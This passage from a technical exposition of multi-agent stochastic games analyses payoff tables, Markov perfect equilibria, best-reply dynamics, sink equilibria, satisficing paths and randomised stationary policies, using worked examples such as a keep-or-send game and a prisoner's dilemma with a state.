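In the printed figures, the first of these policies has the lowest cost of all six from the first state, the second ties for the lowest from the second state, and no policy has the lowest cost from both, which contradicts Blackwell's result. The other cells imply that playing R gives agent 2 an immediate cost of 8 and moves play to the second state. The first policy's cost should therefore be 8 + 0.5 × 17⅓ = 16⅔, so the printed 14⅔ appears to be a slip. With that correction, playing R and then Z is best from both states. The same error appears in the mirror-image cell. An averaged table containing it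 would show the two policies tied at 16, so the error would not be visible.

### Why every starting state needs weight

The proof of equivalence used the condition that every weight is positive. The keep-or-send game shows how much depends on it. At β = 3/4, if agent 1 sends and agent 2 keeps, play goes to state 2 and stays there. Agent 1 then receives 3 at every step, which is worth 12 from state 2 and 0.75 × 12 = 9 from state 1, for an average of 10.5. Agent 2 gets 4 from state 2 and 3 + 0.75 × 4 = 6 from state 1, for an average of 5. The full table, with agent 1's payoff first, is:

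| | Agent 2 keeps | Agent 2 sends |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 keeps | 8, 2 | 3.5, 0 |
| Agent 1 sends | 10.5, 5 | 0, 6 |

In each cell, one agent gains by switching, so the table has no pure equilibrium and the game has no deterministic Markov perfect equilibrium. The payoffs before averaging give a different picture:

| Agent 1, agent 2 | From state 1 | From state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep, keep | 4, 0 | 12, 4 |
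| Keep, send | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Send, keep | 9, 6 | 12, 4 |
| Send, send | 0, 6.86 | 0, 5.14 |

If play always starts in state 1, only the first column of payoffs counts, and "agent 1 keeps, agent 2 sends" becomes a pure equilibrium. Agent 1 gets 4 by keeping and would get 0 by sending. Agent 2 gets 0 whatever its policy, because play never reaches state 2.

Agent 1 keeps only because agent 2's policy is to send play back. That policy doesn't lower agent 2's payoff, because play never reaches state 2. If play did reach state 2 while agent 1's policy was to keep, agent 2 would get 4 by keeping and 0 by sending, so it would not want to carry out its policy.

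Starting always in state 2 produces another such equilibrium, in which both agents keep. Agent 2 keeps because agent 1, once back in state 1, would never send again. Play therefore never leaves state 2, and agent 1 never has to act in state 1. If play did return to state 1 while agent 2's policy was to keep, agent 1 would get 9 by sending and only 4 by keeping. Each starting state thus gives one pure equilibrium, and the two differ, so no joint policy is an equilibrium from both states.

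Any positive weights remove both. With weight 0.9 on state 1 and 0.1 on state 2, all the payoffs change, but every best reply stays the same as with equal weights. The proof requires only that the weights be positive, and the agents could even have different ones. Yan and colleagues' equal weights are therefore convenient but don't affect which cells are equilibria. Yan, Zhang and colleagues use a general starting distribution, which may give some states zero weight, so a pure equilibrium of their table need not be Markov perfect.

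*Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (2023) objects to turning a Markov game into one big one-shot game, because the equilibria of the big game are in general not Markov perfect. They can rely on commitments in situations that play never reaches, which the paper calls often unrealistic. The keep-or-send game has this problem when play has a fixed start. The paper's own games run for a fixed number of periods and can't begin halfway through, so many combinations of state and period may never occur. The objection doesn't apply to a table that gives weight to every state of a discounted game.

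A table with a single starting state is also safe if play reaches every state from there. Suppose a policy's value is below V* in some state that play reaches with positive probability. The agent could raise its value from the start by following the policy until it reaches that state and then switching to a best reply. A policy that is optimal from the start must therefore be optimal in every state it leads to. In the dilemma with e = 0.1, each state follows any joint action with probability at least 0.1, so a table for play that always starts in state 1 has the same equilibria as the averaged table.

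Being able to reach every state isn't enough. Arslan and Yüksel assume for their learning method that some sequence of joint actions leads from any state to any other. The keep-or-send game satisfies this because agent 1 could send at any time, but in the equilibrium where agent 1 keeps, it never sends. Arslan and Yüksel's learners do visit every state, because they sometimes try random actions. If agent 1 occasionally sent at random, agent 2 would reach state 2 and learn that keeping gives it a higher payoff there.

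This is a practical reason to put weight on every state even when the real system always starts in the same one. Agents that make mistakes or experiment will end up in states that their policies avoid, and an equilibrium that relies on bad choices there is unlikely to last. However, Hansen and Nie's definition of an equilibrium for play starting in a given state is coherent, and an agent that never errs has no reason to depart from such an equilibrium. In the keep-or-send game, no pure equilibrium remains if the policies must be an equilibrium from every starting state.

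Ignoring some starting states can also make the table smaller. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (2022) notes that a table over deterministic policies contains duplicates when an agent's own earlier choice makes a later decision unreachable. Suppose an agent always starts in state 1, moves to state 2 or state 3, chooses between two actions there, and then the game ends. It has 2³ = 8 policies but only four ways of playing, because its choice in the state it avoids has no effect. Dropping the duplicates halves the number of rows. If play can start in any of the three states, all eight policies can have different payoffs, so the modeller has to keep them.

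### When an equilibrium is only approximate

Positive weights guarantee that exact equilibria of the table are Markov perfect, but small weights weaken the guarantee for approximate equilibria. Suppose that no agent can raise its average payoff by more than ε. An agent's best reply does at least as well as its current policy from every state, so its gain from state x, multiplied by d(x), is at most ε. The gain from state x can therefore be as large as ε/d(x).

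With equal weights, an agent that can gain at most ε on average can gain at most ε times the number of states from any one state. In a game with 100 states, a joint policy that lets no agent gain more than 0.01 on average may still let one gain 1 from a single state. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) uses "perfect" for approximate equilibria that limit this gain in every state, rather than only on average over a distribution of states.

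Unequal weights can make the gap much wider. Suppose a modeller gives state 1 of the keep-or-send game a weight of 0.999 because play nearly always starts there. "Agent 1 keeps, agent 2 sends" is not an equilibrium, because agent 2 gains 4 by switching to keep whenever play starts in state 2. But its average gain is only 0.001 × 4 = 0.004, compared with 2 under equal weights. Anyone who estimates the payoffs by simulation could easily miss a difference of 0.004 and report an equilibrium that doesn't exist.

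## Finding equilibria and cycles in the payoff table

The pure equilibria of a payoff table are easy to find by hand. If we mark agent 1's highest payoff in each column and agent 2's highest payoff in each row, every cell with both marks is an equilibrium. The marks also show where agents go from the other cells if they keep switching to best replies. The agents may reach an equilibrium or cycle forever.

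### Drawing the strict best reply graph

The strict best reply graph has one node for each joint policy. An arrow leads from one node to another if a single agent can move between them by switching to a best reply that gives it a higher payoff than its current policy. A pure equilibrium is a node with no arrows leading out.

In the prisoner's dilemma with a state, with e = 0.1 and β = 0.9, every policy has exactly one best reply:

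| If the other agent plays | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the best reply is | DD | CD | DD | DD |

Each agent therefore has an arrow out of 12 of the 16 joint policies, for 24 arrows in total. Only (CD, CD) and (DD, DD) have no arrows out. From (CC, CC), either agent can switch to DD, and the other then does the same, so two moves lead to mutual defection. Every joint policy is at most two moves from an equilibrium.

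The reciprocating rule CD is a best reply only to itself, so an agent never switches to it unless the other agent already plays it. This divides the joint policies into three groups:

| Starting joint policies | Number | Equilibria within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents play CD | 1 | (CD, CD) |
| Exactly one agent plays CD | 6 | (CD, CD) and (DD, DD) |
| Neither agent plays CD | 9 | (DD, DD) |

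Seven joint policies can lead to cooperation, and the other nine lead only to defection. For some of the seven, the outcome depends on which agent moves first. At (CD, DD), agent 1 wants to switch to DD and agent 2 wants to switch to CD. Both end up with a payoff of 5 if agent 2 moves first, and 0 if agent 1 does.

Yan and colleagues study a random version of this process, in which each agent is equally likely to make the next move. Agents that start in the middle group reach cooperation half the time. If the starting joint policy is chosen uniformly at random, the chance of cooperation is (1 + 6 × 1/2)/16 = 1/4. The agents end up defecting three times out of four, although both would prefer the cooperative equilibrium.

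The payoffs change with β, but at this error rate the arrows stay the same for every β above 0.625. Below 0.625, DD is the best reply to all four policies, and all 16 joint policies lead to mutual defection.

### Weakly acyclic games

A game is weakly acyclic if, from every joint policy, some path of strict best replies leads to a pure equilibrium. Arslan and Yüksel extended this idea from one-shot games to stochastic games by applying it to stationary deterministic policies. The dilemma is weakly acyclic on both sides of the threshold.

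Having a pure equilibrium is not enough to make a game weakly acyclic, as an example from Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues shows. The row agent chooses T, M or B, the column agent chooses L, C or R, and the row agent's payoff comes first:

| Joint actions | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| (T, L) | 9, 9 |
| (M, C) and (B, R) | 2, 1 |
| (M, R) and (B, C) | 1, 2 |
| The other four | 0, 0 |

The only pure equilibrium is (T, L), which is also the best cell for both agents. But from (M, C), the column agent switches to R, the row agent to B, the column agent back to C, and the row agent back to M. No strict best reply leads out of these four cells.

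A weakly acyclic game can contain cycles, as long as agents can leave each one through best replies. For example, if we raise the row agent's payoff at (T, C) from 0 to 2, T and M become equally good replies to C. At (B, C) the row agent may then switch to T, after which the column agent switches to L. An agent that chooses at random among its best replies will eventually leave the cycle this way.

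Team games have no cycles. All agents share the same payoff, so when one agent makes a strict best reply, the payoff rises for every agent. Play therefore can't return to an earlier joint policy, and since the table is finite, it must stop at a joint policy where no agent can raise the payoff by changing only its own policy.

The same argument works for potential games, in which some function of the joint policy rises whenever a single agent raises its own payoff. The dilemma reduced to CD and DD is an example. One such function is 2.2 at (CD, CD), 1.4 at (DD, DD) and 0 at the two mixed cells. From (CD, DD), agent 2 gains 5 − 2.8 = 2.2 by switching to CD, and agent 1 gains 0 − (−1.4) = 1.4 by switching to DD, and in each case the function rises by the same amount.

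Weak acyclicity doesn't guarantee that the agents reach a good equilibrium. Yongacoglu and colleagues give a one-state team game with two actions. At each step, each agent gets −a if both choose action 1, a if both choose action 2, and −a − 1 if their choices differ, where a is any positive number. Both matching pairs are equilibria, but the better one is worth 2a/(1 − β) more to each agent, or 20a when β = 0.9. This gap can be arbitrarily large because a has no upper limit.

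### Both agents move at once

The graph describes agents that change their policies one at a time, so they need a way to decide whose turn it is. If they all change at once, each agent responds to policies that the others are abandoning.

In the dilemma, suppose both agents switch to their best replies at every revision, starting from (CD, DD). Agent 1 switches to DD because agent 2 defects, and agent 2 switches to CD because agent 1 reciprocates. The next revision takes them from (DD, CD) back to (CD, DD), so they alternate between these two joint policies forever. All six joint policies in which exactly one agent plays CD lead into this cycle. Agents with identical interests can also cycle. In Yongacoglu and colleagues' team game, two agents that start with different actions both switch at every revision and never match.

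Inertia solves this problem without any agreement about turns. In the best reply process with inertia, which Arslan and Yüksel took from earlier work on one-shot games, every agent i follows the same rule at each revision:

1. If its present policy is a best reply to the others' present policies, it keeps that policy.
2. Otherwise, it keeps its policy anyway with probability λⁱ, a number strictly between 0 and 1.
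3. With the remaining probability, it switches to one of its best replies, each equally likely.

In a weakly acyclic game, this process reaches a pure equilibrium with probability one. Let L be the largest number of moves that any joint policy needs to reach an equilibrium by its shortest path. In the dilemma, L is 2. At each step there is a positive chance that the next agent on the path makes the right move while the others stay put. So from any joint policy, the agents have a positive probability of reaching an equilibrium within L steps. There are finitely many joint policies, so the smallest of these probabilities, p, is positive. Once the agents are at an equilibrium, the first rule keeps them there. The chance that they haven't reached one after mL steps is therefore at most (1 − p)ᵐ, which shrinks to zero as m grows.

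In the dilemma with λ = 1/2 for both agents, p is 9/16. After 20 revisions, the chance that the agents are still not at an equilibrium is at most (7/16)¹⁰, or about 0.03%.

Inertia can be too low or too high. At (CD, DD), the deadlock ends when exactly one agent moves, which happens with probability 2λ(1 − λ) at each revision. This probability is 0.5 at λ = 0.5. It is only 0.18 at λ = 0.1, because both agents usually move, and at λ = 0.9, because both usually stay.

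The agents' inertia also affects which equilibrium they reach. If agent 1 starts with CD and agent 2 with any other policy, they end up cooperating with probability

(1 − λ²)/((1 − λ¹) + (1 − λ²)),

where the superscripts number the agents. If agent 1 has inertia 0.9 and agent 2 has inertia 0.1, the probability is 90%. Swapping the two numbers reduces it to 10%. An agent that reciprocates and rarely reconsiders gives the other time to respond in kind.

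### Games that need a simultaneous move

Simultaneous moves can also help. Arslan and Yüksel construct a one-shot game in which single-agent best replies get stuck but joint ones don't. Agents 1 and 2 have three actions each and agent 3 has two. With rewards in place of their costs, and the size of the payoffs set to 1, the joint actions that cause the trouble are:

| Joint action | Rewards | Strict best replies |
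|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1, 0, 0 | agent 2 to (1, 3, 1); agent 3 to (1, 1, 2) |
| (1, 3, 1) | 0, 1, 1 | agent 1 to (3, 3, 1) |
| (3, 3, 1) | 1, 0, 1 | agent 2 to (3, 1, 1) |
| (3, 1, 1) | 0, 1, 1 | agent 1 to (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 2) | 0, 1, 1 | agent 1 to (3, 1, 2) |
| (3, 1, 2) | 1, 1, 0 | agent 3 to (3, 1, 1) |

The game has a pure equilibrium at (2, 3, 2), where each agent gets 1. Single-agent best replies lead to it from all 11 other joint actions.

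Play can leave the cycle at (1, 1, 1), the only one of its six profiles where two agents can each gain by switching actions. If agents 2 and 3 switch at the same time, they reach (1, 3, 2), where every agent gets 0. Agent 1 then switches to action 2, which leads to the equilibrium (2, 3, 2).

Arslan and Yüksel therefore define a wider class of weakly acyclic games, in which several agents may make strict best replies in the same step. This class includes every game that is weakly acyclic under single-agent steps, as well as this example. Their convergence proof carries over unchanged because, in the process with inertia, any group of dissatisfied agents has a positive probability of moving together.

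### A cycle with no equilibrium

The keep-or-send game at β = 3/4 has no pure equilibrium, so no way of timing the moves leads to one. The four joint policies form a single cycle in the strict best reply graph. When both agents keep, agent 1 switches to sending and agent 2 then does the same. Agent 1 goes back to keeping, and agent 2 follows. At each joint policy only one agent gains by switching, so simultaneous revision makes no difference. Inertia only slows the cycle. With λ = 1/2, a full round takes eight revisions on average instead of four.

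Zinkevich and colleagues generated random turn-taking games to estimate how common such games are. They drew 1,000 for each combination of state and action counts, with whole-number rewards from 0 to 99 and one randomly chosen next state for each action. They then ran value iteration, which updates the values repeatedly and lets the agent whose turn it is choose its best action each time. Among the games whose values had not settled, 48% had no equilibrium in stationary deterministic policies. These made up to 5% of the games in a set. The other 52% had an equilibrium, but value iteration did not find it.

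At least 95% of the random games in every set had a pure equilibrium. Pure equilibria are much less common in one-shot tables with independent random payoffs. In a two-by-two table, the two agents' best replies can combine in 16 equally likely ways. Two of these form a cycle, so one table in eight has no pure equilibrium. The share of tables without one rises towards 1/e, or about 37%, as the table grows. A stochastic game's table is less random because each agent's payoffs for different policies come from the same rewards and transitions.

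The 5% figure applies only to this way of generating games and to β = 0.75. The keep-or-send game has a pure equilibrium when β is at most 1/2, so the share could well differ at other discount factors. Zinkevich and colleagues didn't report how many of their random games with simultaneous moves lacked a pure equilibrium.

### Sink equilibria

When a table has no pure equilibrium, the strict best reply graph still shows where the agents end up. A sink equilibrium is a set of joint policies in which strict best replies lead from each member to every other, and none leads out of the set. Goemans and colleagues introduced the idea in 2005, and Yan and colleagues apply it to the payoff table of a stochastic game. A pure equilibrium is a sink equilibrium with one member. The dilemma has two sink equilibria, each a single joint policy. The keep-or-send game has one, containing all four joint policies.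 The three-agent game has two, one containing the six joint actions in its table and the other containing only (2, 3, 2).

Every finite game has at least one sink equilibrium. Two joint policies belong to the same group if strict best replies lead from each to the other. Once play leaves a group, it can't return, because the groups would then be one. There are finitely many groups, so a path that keeps moving to new groups eventually reaches one with no way out, which is a sink equilibrium. If each agent that can gain by switching policies gets the next turn with positive probability and can choose any of its best replies, play ends up in a sink equilibrium with probability one.

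A game is weakly acyclic exactly when every sink equilibrium has a single member. Agents that start in a larger sink equilibrium can't reach a pure equilibrium by strict best replies. If there are no larger ones, every joint policy has a path of strict best replies to a pure equilibrium.

Many results on learning in games use a different solution concept, the coarse correlated equilibrium. A referee draws a joint policy from a probability distribution that the agents know, and tells each agent its part. Before the draw, each agent may instead commit to a fixed policy. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no agent expects to gain by committing when the others follow the referee. Every finite game has one, because every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed, and every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium.

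Yan and colleagues show that neither idea contains the other. In one of their games, two agents play matching pennies, where the winner gets 1 point and the loser gets 0, but each agent also has a safe policy. If the safe policy pays 0.75 against either heads or tails, it is never a best reply to them, because winning pays 1. The four coin cells then form the only sink equilibrium. The two agents' payoffs sum to 1 in each of these cells, so if a referee draws only from them, at least one agent expects 0.5 or less. That agent would do better to commit to the safe policy, so no coarse correlated equilibrium uses only these four cells.

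In the dilemma, by contrast, a coarse correlated equilibrium covers two joint policies that belong to different sink equilibria. If the referee tosses a fair coin between (CD, CD) and (DD, DD), each agent's expected payoff is 2.5. Committing to CD would give an agent 1.8, committing to DD would give it 1.4, and either of the other two policies would give it less than zero. Neither agent gains by committing to a single policy, so the coin toss is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

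A sink equilibrium is where agents end up if they switch to best replies one at a time, whereas a coarse correlated equilibrium is a distribution of play that no agent would opt out of in advance. Yan and colleagues conclude that algorithms designed to find coarse correlated equilibria can't be used directly to find good sink equilibria.

Researchers have also tried to use sink equilibria to predict what happens when agents adjust gradually. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) studies the replicator dynamic, in which each agent has a probability for each of its policies and continuously raises the probabilities of those with a higher payoff than its current average. The paper defines sink equilibria on a graph that has an arrow for every improvement, not only for best replies. An attractor is a smallest set of the agents' probabilities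 that draws in all nearby play. Earlier work had proved that every attractor contains at least one sink equilibrium, and researchers conjectured that each contains exactly one.

Biggar and Papadimitriou disproved the conjecture by constructing games with two sink equilibria but only one attractor. The cause is what they call a local source, a joint policy in the sink equilibrium where several agents would each gain by moving alone but would leave the sink equilibrium if they moved together. In the three-agent game, the joint action (1, 1, 1) is a local source. Agents 2 and 3 each gain by moving alone but gain nothing if both move. If both gradually shift probability to their new actions, (1, 3, 2), which lies outside the sink equilibrium, also gets a positive probability. Agents that adjust together can therefore leave the six joint actions of the sink equilibrium, although agents that move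 one at a time can't.

Sink equilibria do match attractors in potential games and in two-player games with opposed interests. For other two-player games, Biggar and Papadimitriou add a condition for this match, which one can check on two-by-two parts of the table.

They also note that sink equilibria, unlike mixed equilibria, are quick to compute, in time almost proportional to the size of the table. This helps less for a stochastic game, because the table grows exponentially with the number of states.

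### Letting dissatisfied agents try anything

In the game with the 9, 9 equilibrium, best-replying agents get stuck in a cycle where each gets 1 or 2. To escape, an agent must accept a lower payoff for one revision. At (M, C), for example, the column agent gets 1 and is the only one that can gain by switching. If it switches to L instead of its best reply, its payoff drops to 0, but the row agent then switches to T, its best reply, and both get 9.

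This is an example of a satisficing path. An agent is satisfied if its policy is a best reply to the others' policies. A satisficing path is a sequence of joint policies in which, at each step, satisfied agents keep their policies and dissatisfied agents may switch to any policy. Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues call a game generalised weakly acyclic if, from every joint policy, some satisficing path leads to a pure equilibrium. Every path of strict best replies is a satisficing path, so every weakly acyclic game belongs to this class. The class is strictly larger because it also includes the game with 9, 9, which is not weakly acyclic.

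Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues prove that these are exactly the games in which a simple random search always reaches a pure equilibrium. At each revision, satisfied agents keep their policies, and every dissatisfied agent draws one of its policies at random. The search succeeds by the same proof as for best replies with inertia, with satisficing paths in place of best reply paths. Conversely, if no satisficing path leads from some joint policy to a pure equilibrium, a search that starts there can't reach one.

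In the dilemma, this search can reach cooperation from 15 of the 16 joint policies instead of seven. However, the probability of cooperating from a random start is still 1/4, because the search can also find mutual defection from almost anywhere. It also takes longer to reach an equilibrium, averaging six revisions from (CC, CC) compared with about 2.7 for best replies with λ = 1/2. The search is much slower in larger games. With ten states and four actions, an agent that draws policies at random hits any particular one about once in a million tries.

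### When satisficing paths exist

A two-agent game is generalised weakly acyclic if it has a pure equilibrium in which each agent's policy is its only best reply. When both agents are dissatisfied, they can switch to their equilibrium policies at once. When only one is dissatisfied, it can switch to its equilibrium policy. The other agent's only best reply is then its own equilibrium policy, so it either plays that policy already or is dissatisfied and can switch to it. Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues show that it is enough for one of the two agents to have a unique best reply at the equilibrium.

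If neither agent meets this condition, the path may not exist. Another of their games has the same actions but these payoffs:

| Joint actions | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| (T, L) | 1, 1 |
| (M, L), (B, L), (M, C) and (B, R) | 1, 0 |
| (T, C), (T, R), (M, R) and (B, C) | 0, 1 |

The only pure equilibrium is again (T, L). At (M, C), the row agent is satisfied and the column agent is not. If the column agent moves to L, the row agent gets 1 whatever it does, so it stays satisfied and doesn't move to T. If the column agent moves to R, it becomes satisfied and the row agent becomes dissatisfied. If the row agent then moves to T, the column agent gets 1 whatever it does, so it stays satisfied and doesn't move to L. Exactly one agent is free to move at any time, but both must move to reach the equilibrium.

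With three or more agents, the search may never reach even an equilibrium in which every agent has only one best reply. Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues construct a three-agent game whose only pure equilibrium gives each agent a payoff of 9. When exactly two agents are satisfied, the third can become satisfied only by making exactly one of the others dissatisfied. The number of satisfied agents therefore stays at two, and the search never reaches the equilibrium.

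They also give a condition that rules this out. When any group of agents is fixed at its equilibrium policies, the remaining agents play a smaller game. If the remaining agents' equilibrium policies are always the only pure equilibrium of that game, then until all agents play the equilibrium, at least one agent that has not yet moved to its equilibrium policy is dissatisfied. Such agents can switch one after another until they all play the equilibrium.

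Their two-state stochastic game with six policies per agent shows that the wider class matters for stochastic games too. Strict best replies keep the agents in a cycle of four joint policies, where each agent's discounted cost from the first state is 16 or 17, compared with 0 at the equilibrium. In one of the four joint policies, agent 2 has a cost of 17 and is dissatisfied. If it switches to its equilibrium policy, its cost rises to 18, but agent 1 then has an incentive to switch to its own equilibrium policy, which brings both costs down to 0.

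### Satisficing paths with randomised strategies

The keep-or-send game is not generalised weakly acyclic, because it has no pure equilibrium. It does have an equilibrium if agents may randomise over the rows and columns of the table. *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues, 2024) proves that in every finite one-shot game, a satisficing path leads from any list of mixed strategies to a Nash equilibrium.

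Their proof first makes as many agents as possible dissatisfied, because only dissatisfied agents are free to move. In matching pennies, for example, the row agent wins at heads–heads and is satisfied, so only the column agent may move. If the column agent switches to tails, it becomes satisfied and the row agent becomes dissatisfied, which continues the usual cycle. Suppose the column agent instead shows tails with probability 0.75. It is still dissatisfied, because always showing tails would be better, and the row agent is now dissatisfied too, because it should switch to tails. Both agents can then jump to the equilibrium, where each shows heads half the time and tails half the time.

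In games with more agents, some may stay satisfied whatever the others do. The last step then changes the strategies of the dissatisfied agents, which could make the satisfied ones dissatisfied. The proof shows that the dissatisfied agents can always reach an equilibrium while the satisfied agents keep their strategies.

Known results are narrower for stochastic games with stationary randomised policies. *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) covers two-agent games and symmetric games, in which the agents are interchangeable. In its results, an agent counts as satisfied if it is within ε of its best reply, and the path leads to a joint policy in which every agent is satisfied. The two-agent result holds for every ε above zero.

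Learning agents need this tolerance because they estimate their payoffs and can't tell an exact best reply from a very close one. In a finite table of deterministic policies, a small enough ε leaves the satisficing paths unchanged. There are infinitely many randomised policies, and a random draw has probability zero of hitting an exact equilibrium. Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues list the existence of approximate satisficing paths in general games with three or more agents as an open question. The proof for exact paths relies on agents being exactly indifferent between some of their actions, which doesn't carry over to approximate best replies.

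## Randomised policies and policies with memory

When a payoff table has no pure equilibrium, as in the keep-or-send game at β = 3/4, the agents need policies that the table leaves out. They can randomise, or they can react to more than the current state. To randomise, an agent can either draw one stationary deterministic policy before play begins and keep it, or draw a new action at every visit to a state. The two methods are equivalent in a single-step game, but in a stochastic game they lead to different payoffs, and only drawing a new action each time is safe against an opponent with a memory.

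### Every finite discounted game has a stationary equilibrium

As Fink and Takahashi proved, every finite discounted stochastic game has a Markov perfect equilibrium in which agents draw their actions afresh at every visit. Fink's proof has four steps:

1. Take any joint policy x, which may be randomised. Each agent faces a Markov decision process if the others follow x, and contraction gives it exactly one set of optimal values.
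2. Let φ(x) be the set of all joint policies in which every agent plays a best reply to x. An agent may mix its optimal actions in any proportions, so φ(x) is convex, which means that any average of two members is also a member.
3. Best replies survive limits. If a sequence of joint policies converges to x, and best replies to them converge to y, then y belongs to φ(x).
4. Kakutani's theorem says that a map with these properties on a closed, bounded and convex set has a fixed point, a joint policy x that belongs to φ(x). Every agent in x is then playing a best reply to the others.

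Takahashi searches for the values and the policies together, as one fixed point, using a more general version of Kakutani's theorem.

In the keep-or-send game, agent 1's best reply is to send if agent 2 sends with probability below 5/12, and to keep if that probability is higher. Agent 2's best reply is to keep if agent 1 sends with probability below 2/3, and to send if that probability is higher. Both agents play best replies only at the fixed point, where agent 1 sends with probability 2/3 and agent 2 with probability 5/12. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that every game of this type has exactly one stationary equilibrium.

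The proof fails for deterministic policies because they don't form a convex set. The average of "keep" and "send" is a coin toss, which isn't deterministic. But Fink points out that the proof still works if the agents have to choose from a smaller set that is closed and convex, so an equilibrium also exists if, for example, every agent must try each action at least 1% of the time.

### Why the number of states matters

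Fink remarks that the argument extends to countably many states if the rewards are bounded. It doesn't extend to a continuum of states. *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium* (Levy, 2013) gives two counterexamples with finitely many players and actions.

In the first, a state contains an infinite sequence of entries, each 1 or −1. One player at a time chooses left or right, and then the game either ends or moves to the state with the first entry removed. If the first entry is 1, the player wants to match the next player's choice, and if it is −1, the player wants to choose the opposite. The players take turns in a cycle so long that each cares little about their own next turn.

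Roughly speaking, changing any single entry, however far along the sequence, should reverse the first player's choice. But expected payoffs are only defined if policies are reasonably regular functions of the state, and rules that look at only the first k entries can approximate any such function closely. These rules ignore entry k + 1, which should matter as much as the first. Randomising doesn't help because Levy chose the payoffs so that the players in the two states that can lead to a given next state are never both indifferent.

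In Levy's game, no stationary joint policy comes within a certain margin of equilibrium, even after small changes to the rewards, transitions or discount factor. Rounding a continuous state to a grid can therefore mislead. The grid game is finite and has a stationary equilibrium, but if the players used those policies in Levy's game, some player could gain more than that margin by deviating.

The second example has random transitions that meet a smoothness condition common in economics. It has no exact stationary equilibrium at any discount factor, although approximate ones exist. Levy notes that earlier work had shown that equilibria in policies with memory exist for games with general state spaces, so these examples lack only stationary equilibria.

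### One draw before play, or one at each visit

In the keep-or-send game, each agent must make the other indifferent between keeping and sending. If agent 1 chooses its action at random at each visit, it is indifferent in state 1 when both actions are worth 4, the value of always keeping. Sending is worth 0.75 times the value of state 2, so state 2 must be worth 16/3 to agent 1. If agent 2 sends with probability q, state 2 is worth 7(1 − q) + 3q to agent 1, which gives q = 5/12. The same reasoning for agent 2 shows that agent 1 must send with probability 2/3.

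If each agent draws a whole policy before play, the averaged payoff table applies. Suppose that agent 1 draws "send" with probability p. Agent 2 then expects 2(1 − p) + 5p from keeping and 6p from sending, and these are equal at p = 2/3. Agent 1 is indifferent when 8(1 − q) + 3.5q = 10.5(1 − q), which again gives q = 5/12. The probabilities are the same but the payoffs are not:

| When the agents draw | Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2's payoff |
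|---|---|---|
| Once, before play | 6.125 | 4 |
| At each visit | 4.667 | 4.667 |

If the agents draw their actions only once, there is a 7/18 chance that agent 1 sends and agent 2 keeps. Play then stays in state 2 for ever, where agent 1 gets its best reward. If they draw again at each visit to a state, agent 2 sends play back after an average of 2.4 steps in state 2.

The probabilities agree only because the two starting states have equal weight. If state 1 has weight 0.9, the single-draw equilibrium changes to 0.311 for agent 1 and 0.536 for agent 2. The equilibrium with a draw at each visit doesn't change, because it makes each agent indifferent in the state where it acts.

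In the prisoner's dilemma with a state (e = 0.1, β = 0.9), the two kinds of randomisation give different probabilities even with equal weights. If each agent draws a policy once, it picks the reciprocating rule with probability 7/18 and always defects otherwise, for a payoff of 1.09. If agents draw an action at each visit to a state, there is an equilibrium in which both cooperate with probability 5/6 in state 1 and always defect in state 2, for a payoff of 2.33. A mixed equilibrium of the payoff table is therefore a poor guide to what agents would do if they randomised at each visit.

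### A single draw is predictable

An agent that draws its policy before play repeats its choice at every later visit, so an opponent that remembers the first choice can predict the rest. Suppose that two agents repeat matching pennies with discount factor β = 0.9. Each draws "always heads" or "always tails" with probability 1/2, which is an equilibrium of the payoff table and worth 0 to both. If one agent instead bases its later moves on the other's first move, it expects 0 at the first step and wins 1 at every later step, for a total of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. If the other agent tossed a fresh coin at each step, its past moves would not help predict its later ones.

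In the keep-or-send game, agent 2 can gain just by noticing where play starts. Against a single draw by agent 1, its payoffs are:

| Agent 2's policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Always send | 4.571 | 3.429 | 4 |
| Send if play started in state 1, otherwise keep | 4.571 | 4 | 4.286 |

If play starts in state 1 and reaches state 2, agent 2 knows that agent 1 drew "send", so it can safely send play back. If play starts in state 2, agent 1 may have drawn "keep", in which case agent 2 would lose all its later rewards by sending.

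Agent 1 gains more from memory. It can send in state 1 until agent 2 sends play back, and then keep forever. This policy is worth 7.219 on average, compared with 6.125 in the supposed equilibrium.

In a pure equilibrium of the payoff table, no agent gains by switching to a policy with memory, but this guarantee doesn't extend to mixed equilibria. It does hold if every agent draws a new action at each visit to a state, because the others' policies are then stationary. A mixed equilibrium of the table is therefore best read as a prediction about agents that commit to a policy in advance, or as a distribution over many separate pairs of agents, such as entrants in a competition.

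### Why Q-factors can't recover the randomisation

Single-agent methods compute Q-factors and pick the action with the largest one. At the stationary equilibrium of the keep-or-send game, keeping and sending are both worth 4 to the agent choosing, so its Q-factors don't determine how often it should do either. The right frequency is the one that makes the other agent indifferent between its own actions.

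One might hope to find that frequency by looking at both agents' Q-factors. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that this doesn't work either. For every game of this type, there is another with the same Q-factors and a different equilibrium. Changing some rewards in the keep-or-send game gives an example:

| State and choice | Original rewards | Changed rewards | Q-factors in both games |
|---|---|---|---|
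| 1, agent 1 keeps | 1, 0 | 1, 0.25 | 4, 4 |
| 1, agent 1 sends | 0, 3 | 0.25, 3 | 4, 6 |
| 2, agent 2 keeps | 3, 1 | 3.25, 1 | 7, 4 |
| 2, agent 2 sends | 0, 0 | 0, 0.25 | 3, 4 |

In the changed game, both agents send with probability 1/2 in equilibrium, instead of 2/3 and 5/12. A program that stored only the last column couldn't distinguish the changed game from the original.

The missing information is the value of each state. State 2 is worth 5.333 to agent 1 in the original game and 5 in the changed one. This value is an average of 7 and 3, weighted by how often agent 2 keeps and sends, so agent 2's probability of keeping can be calculated from it. Zinkevich and colleagues suggest in a footnote that storing both kinds of value might avoid the problem, but they knew of no algorithm that did so.

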